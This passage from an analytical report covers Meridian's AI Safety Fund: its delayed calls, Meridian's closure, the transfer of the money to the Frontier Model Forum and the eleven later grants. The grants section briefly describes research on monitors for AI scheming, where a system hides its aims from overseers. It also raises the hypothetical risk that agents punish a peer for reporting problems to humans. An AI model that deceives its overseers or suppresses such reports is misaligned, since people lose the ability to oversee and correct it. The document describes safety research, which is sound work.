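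Accessibility is a more awkward problem. If the team publishes its tasks, developers may end up training later models on them, and those models will do well because they have seen the tasks before. Meridian allowed limited access where openness might cause harm or compromise privacy, but it did not mention this kind of contamination, so to limit access the team would have to argue that spoiling the test counts as harm.

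The ethics criterion could also limit a team's tests. One biosecurity topic was whether AI models could help someone hide suspicious work from outside laboratories. But researchers could not mislead those laboratories without their informed consent, and a laboratory that knows about a test may be more alert than usual.

The calls give no weights for the criteria, though these can decide who wins. Suppose a rival proposal from a famous laboratory scores two points higher than the invented study on impact and two higher on technical qualifications, but six lower on the other criteria combined. The invented study wins by two points if all eight criteria count equally, but loses by two if impact and qualifications count double.

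Meridian wrote that proposals "must" meet parts of the criteria on relevance, peer review and ethics, but mostly used "should" for equity and accessibility. Reviewers may have treated the first group as requirements and the second as points in a proposal's favor. Many funders let reviewers decide how to weigh criteria, but publishing even rough weights would have helped applicants decide where to focus their effort and made it easier to check that reviewers had treated critics of the donors fairly.

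### A late start and a short window

In its launch notice of October 2023, which Granted AI reproduces, Meridian promised a call for proposals "within the next few months". The first open call came almost thirteen months after the launch. The invited round had funded some projects in the meantime, but it was no substitute for an open call.

The AISF took almost fifteen months to go from its announcement to its first application deadline, while a similar British program took about six. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the country's AI Safety Institute invited bids for grants of up to £200,000 from an £8.5 million fund. The government had announced that fund in May 2024, and applications closed on 26 November. Some of the AISF's delay was understandable, since Meridian had to write a conflict policy, a grant agreement and rules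 for reviewers.

Applicants had nine weeks for the November calls and less than seven for the December one, and both periods included the year-end holidays. They had only a week, until 25 November, to send questions about the November calls. The University of California, Santa Cruz, sent the opportunity to its researchers on 4 December, nine days after that deadline (UCSC 2024). Those who first heard of the fund this way could read Meridian's answers to other people but could not ask about their own case. The university's internal deadline for submitting plans further shortened their time. For the December call, Meridian took questions through an online form but warned that holiday absences would delay its replies.

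More seriously, the calls went out so late that the last deadline fell only a few months before Meridian announced it was closing. If Meridian had issued them in early 2024, it could have chosen the projects that summer and supervised most of their work itself.

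## Meridian's closure, the transfer of the fund and the second round of grants

Meridian announced its closure on 12 May 2025, just over three months after the last of the three calls closed. No grants from those calls had yet been announced. It blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for US nonprofits. Kevin Cavanaugh, the board chair, said that recent policy shifts had added to an "already-challenging financial picture" and that Meridian was "out of runway".

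The board put Laurie Ristino, Meridian's general counsel, in charge. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff, finish or hand over its projects, and find new fiscal sponsors for the organizations it sponsored, all by the end of September. It was also looking for bridge funding, apparently because it could not pay for an orderly closure itself.

Meridian Prime, the affiliated charity that held the fund's money, gave more specific reasons for the closure in its final tax return. According to the data on Siviq, a site that republishes US nonprofit filings, the charity and its two associated organizations closed because of lost federal funding, shifting philanthropic support and a lack of new projects. The return does not list the federal awards they lost. Meridian's largest federal awards had come from the Department of Agriculture and from the US Agency for International Development, which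 the Trump administration was then dismantling. Meridian had no unrestricted reserves, so it could not wait for other work to replace the lost awards.

Cavanaugh and Ristino called the closure a "wake-up call" for foundations, and Meridian argued in its announcement that unrestricted funding can help struggling nonprofits survive. Meridian Prime's accounts show that the charity began its last fiscal year with $10.7 million in cash, but only $121,114 of its net assets was free of donor restrictions. Meridian therefore could not use research money to rescue itself, which was good for the researchers who were waiting for grants.

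Meridian's archived website, which is due to stay online until July 2027, dates the closure to July 2025. That date probably refers to the end of Meridian's work, because Meridian Prime was still sending money to Meridian Institute in August. The Frontier Model Forum's pages about the fund give June 2025 as the date of Meridian's announcement, which is a month too late.

### Where the money went

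Meridian Prime sent most of the fund to the Forum 30 days after the announcement. Its final return lists five cash transfers.

| Date in 2025 | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Frontier Model Forum | $7,000,000 |
| 26 June | EarthShare, an environmental charity | $141,371 |
| 1 August | EarthShare | $61,442 |
| 12 August | Frontier Model Forum | $554,260 |
| 12 August | Meridian Institute | $413,674 |

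The Forum therefore received about $7.55 million, more than 90% of the total. Keeping the fund in a separate charity seems to have protected the money, since it reached a successor while the parent organization was failing. The return lists no reason for the payment to Meridian Institute. Meridian Prime had no employees of its own, so it may have owed the Institute for staff time.

In the rest of the return, Meridian Prime reported no income or spending for the year and removed its $11.2 million of opening net assets through a single accounting adjustment. It explained that during the closure it had lost several important financial staff and access to its financial management system. The five transfers total $8.2 million, which leaves about $3.0 million of the opening net assets without a published explanation.

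Grants from the invited round probably account for most of that. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the round at $4 million for 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. They worked on biosafety evaluations, ways of dealing with dangerous capabilities, and the detection of deceptive behavior by AI systems. Meridian Prime reported no grant payments for its 2024 fiscal year, so it may have paid much of the $4 million in the year that its final return leaves blank. (It may also have recorded some grants under other expenses, which came to $1.9 million in 2024.)

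In its annual report, the Forum describes the AISF as a $12 million initiative, a more exact figure than the usual "more than $10 million". If Meridian paid $4 million to the first grantees and passed $7.55 million to the Forum, about $450,000, less than 4% of the fund, was left for administration and everything else. This estimate is rough because the totals are rounded and it ignores interest, but it gives no reason to suspect a large loss.

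Meridian Prime also answered "no" when the return asked about any significant diversion of assets. That answer is weaker evidence than usual, because no independent accountant had audited the final year's statements and the charity could not access its own financial system.

### A change of administrator during the review

Meridian had all the proposals by 31 January 2025. The Forum received the first $7 million in June, awarded the grants in November and announced them on 11 December. Applicants to the November calls waited more than ten months for the public announcement, enough time for many of them to have done a good part of the research.

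A wait like this disrupts AI research. A team that had planned in January to test the latest models would have had to choose newer ones by November, and possibly redesign tests that had become too easy. University groups also cannot easily hold a research position open while a fund changes administrators.

It is unclear who made the final selection. According to the annual report, the Frontier Model Forum awarded the grants. The Forum's announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or explain how the work was split. Meridian had more than three months to review proposals before it announced its closure, so it may have scored them all and left the Forum to approve a ranked list. But the Forum then took about five months after receiving the money, long enough to carry out a new review.

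The difference matters because the companies had promised in 2023 that an advisory committee including independent experts would support Meridian's work. Neither the announcement nor the annual report mentions that committee. The change of administrator had little effect on this round if Meridian's reviewers had ranked the proposals and the Forum followed their ranking. But if the Forum's staff reviewed the proposals afresh, an industry body chose which outsiders would get money to test its members' products.

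Applicants had confirmed that they could sign Meridian's standard grant agreement, but Meridian Prime could hardly make year-long commitments in the summer it closed, so the Forum presumably had to sign the agreements itself. Any first-round grants still in progress also needed a new organization to receive reports and make payments. The Forum's public accounts of the transfer do not cover either arrangement.

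### What changed under the Forum

In its statements, the Forum attributed the transfer to Meridian's closure and did not discuss other possible hosts. The Forum was the obvious emergency choice because it had helped create the fund and knew its purpose. Searching for another independent administrator would have further delayed the grants and left the money longer with an organization that was losing its finance staff.

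An independent host was at least possible, since Meridian Prime sent some of its other money to EarthShare, a charity. The Forum is a business association under section 501(c)(6), so it can exist to promote its members' shared interests, whereas a charity must serve the public. When a charity closes, its remaining assets must still go to charitable purposes, so the Forum should have received the fund on condition that it spent the money on public-interest research. The tax return does not include the terms of the transfer, which would show how firmly the Forum is bound by that condition.

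The Forum's members also control its board. In its return for the year to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces, the Forum reported that each voting member could appoint one director. The annual report lists six directors, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in May 2024 and were not among the fund's announced donors, now had seats on the board of the organization running the fund, while the four philanthropic donors had none.

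The directors did not necessarily pick the grants. All six have policy, governance or public affairs jobs at their companies, and the Forum's staff may well have handled the fund without them. The Forum has a conflict-of-interest policy under which directors sign a yearly statement, and some must disclose financial interests and family relationships. Such a policy can reveal that a director owns shares in a grantee, but it is poorly suited to the main conflict, which is that every director works for a company whose products the grantees might test.

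The Forum also had little experience of grantmaking. It hired its first employee other than the executive director in March 2024. For the year to June 2024, it reported no grants and an income of $2 million, all from membership dues. The first transfer from Meridian Prime was more than twice the Forum's operating revenue for the following year, which was $3 million.

On the other hand, the Forum's closeness to the AI companies could help grantees bring their results to people who could act on them and get access to models, such as the one without safeguards that the bacterial threat team had lacked. But there is no promise of special access in either the grant announcement or the annual report.

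The Frontier Model Forum also began to present the fund more as its own achievement. On 13 June 2025, two days after the first transfer, it described the virology and bacterial tests as research that it had supported through its work with the AISF. The Forum's executive director wrote in the annual report that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, so the figure may include money that the Forum had not yet awarded.

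### The eleven grants

The Forum announced the recipients and project titles in one list, so the grouping below is based on the titles. The placement of FutureHouse, SecureBio and FAR.AI is less certain because their project titles would fit more than one call.

| Subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | BioSentinel, an AI tool for detecting biological threats that imitate known proteins |
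| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biological risks |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI systems that design experiments |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable mass harm |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | A comparison of people's cybersecurity work with and without AI |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | An "ICS" benchmark and an uplift study |
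| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Tests of the cyber risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| AI agents and oversight | Apollo Research | *Building black box scheming monitors for Frontier AI agents* |
| AI agents and oversight | FAR.AI | *Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models* |
| AI agents and oversight | Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute | Decentralized oversight for networks of agents |
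| AI agents and oversight | University of Toronto | A study of how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |

Most of the biosecurity money went to measuring danger, as the call had suggested. SecureBio's new project, a test of agents, follows naturally from its virology test, because a model can answer questions well without being able to complete a long task. An agent has to plan the steps, use software, notice its own errors and keep going, so the new test is closer to what a malicious user would want an agent to do.

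Caltech's project is the main exception, because it is about defense. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests by comparing each sequence with those of known toxins and germs. AI design tools may be able to produce a protein that works like a toxin but has a quite different sequence, which a simple comparison could miss. A detector for such proteins would be useful, but its link to general-purpose frontier models is not obvious. The reviewers probably took a generous view of the call's requirement that projects apply directly to those models.

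At least two of the three cybersecurity grants pay for studies that compare people working with and without AI. Nemesys's project is explicitly an uplift study. "ICS" most likely stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places such as power stations and water plants. Morgan State, a historically Black university in Baltimore, is comparing human performance in cybersecurity operations.

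These studies are hard to do well because they need many participants. Suppose half of the participants can complete a task without AI and 70% can with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a team needs about 90 people in each group, or 180 in all. Adding a third group with an expert coach, one of the comparisons Meridian had suggested, would raise the total to about 270. People with security skills are expensive to recruit, so a team with around $470,000 and one year may have to settle for a smaller study that can detect only large effects.

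The Illinois project deals with agents that can use a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Many cybersecurity tests have a model enter commands in a text window, which leaves out attacks that depend on websites and ordinary office programs, such as changing a setting in an administrator's account. Tests that include those programs should measure the danger better, but they are slower to build and harder to score.

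Two of the other projects study groups of agents. The Toronto team studies sanctioning, the ways members of a group punish someone who breaks its rules. In experiments with people, players often contribute more to a shared pot when they can fine those who contribute nothing. The same might hold for AI agents that trade or work together, and a group of them could then partly police itself. Sanctioning could also do harm, for example if agents learned to punish a member that reported a problem to its human supervisors. The Institute for Decentralized AI is studying how to oversee a large network of agents without relying on one central supervisor.

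Apollo Research's project aims to detect scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. A black-box monitor looks only at what the system does and writes, so outsiders can use one without access to the model's internal workings. FAR.AI's project aims to measure the gap between models' safeguards and the people who try to defeat them.

None of the eleven titles mentions synthetic media, although the December call covered it. The annual report nevertheless lists synthetic content among the risks the round addresses. Perhaps the proposals on that subject were weaker, or the reviewers thought it less urgent.

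Several teams on the list could publish results that make the models of the Forum's members look dangerous or poorly protected, so the list does not suggest that the Forum avoided embarrassing subjects. But the round is weak evidence of what the Forum would fund if it chose the topics itself, because the applicants wrote their proposals for Meridian's calls before the Forum took over, and the Forum did not publish the titles of the about 90 rejected proposals.

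### The size of the grants and the odds of winning

The announcement gives the total as more than $5 million, an average of at least $455,000 per grant. The annual report gives it as more than $5.2 million, which raises the average to about $473,000, some 40% higher than in the invited round. Both averages fit the grant sizes in all three of Meridian's calls.

Meridian apparently aimed to fund 8 to 10 projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity. By the grouping above, the Forum funded seven, or eight if FAR.AI's project counts as cybersecurity, so the result was close to the plan despite the change of administrator.

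There were over 100 proposals for 11 grants, so at most about one in nine succeeded. If the average proposal asked for as much as the average winner received, the applicants together requested more than $47 million. The Forum had received about $7.55 million from Meridian Prime, so it would have had to reject most proposals even if it had spent all of that money.

The Forum did not award all of the transferred money in the second round. Subtracting that round from the transfers leaves up to $2.3 million, enough for almost five more grants of average size. Some of that may have been needed for administration or for final payments to first-round grantees. The Forum may also have thought that the next-best proposals were not good enough, or that ten-month-old ideas were no longer the best use of the money. Any of these would be a sensible reason, but the Forum has not said which applied.

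### The fund in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that deal with urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety and security. It announced this plan in December 2025, and its page about the fund still had the same wording in August 2026. The page listed only two rounds of grants. In September 2026, the Forum's news list had nothing about the fund more recent than the December announcement.

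The plan suggests a change in how the Forum finds grantees, as well as a smaller budget. While Meridian ran the fund, the Frontier Model Forum invited researchers interested in future rounds to fill in a form. By August 2026 its page had no such invitation and no date for another call. With about $2 million and a short list of specific problems, the Forum could reasonably approach the few teams able to solve them directly. That would be quick but would bring back the drawbacks of the invited round, this time without an outside administrator to choose the teams.

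Meridian's calls had limited projects to one year. If the Forum kept that limit, the teams that received grants in November 2025 were due to finish around the end of 2026.
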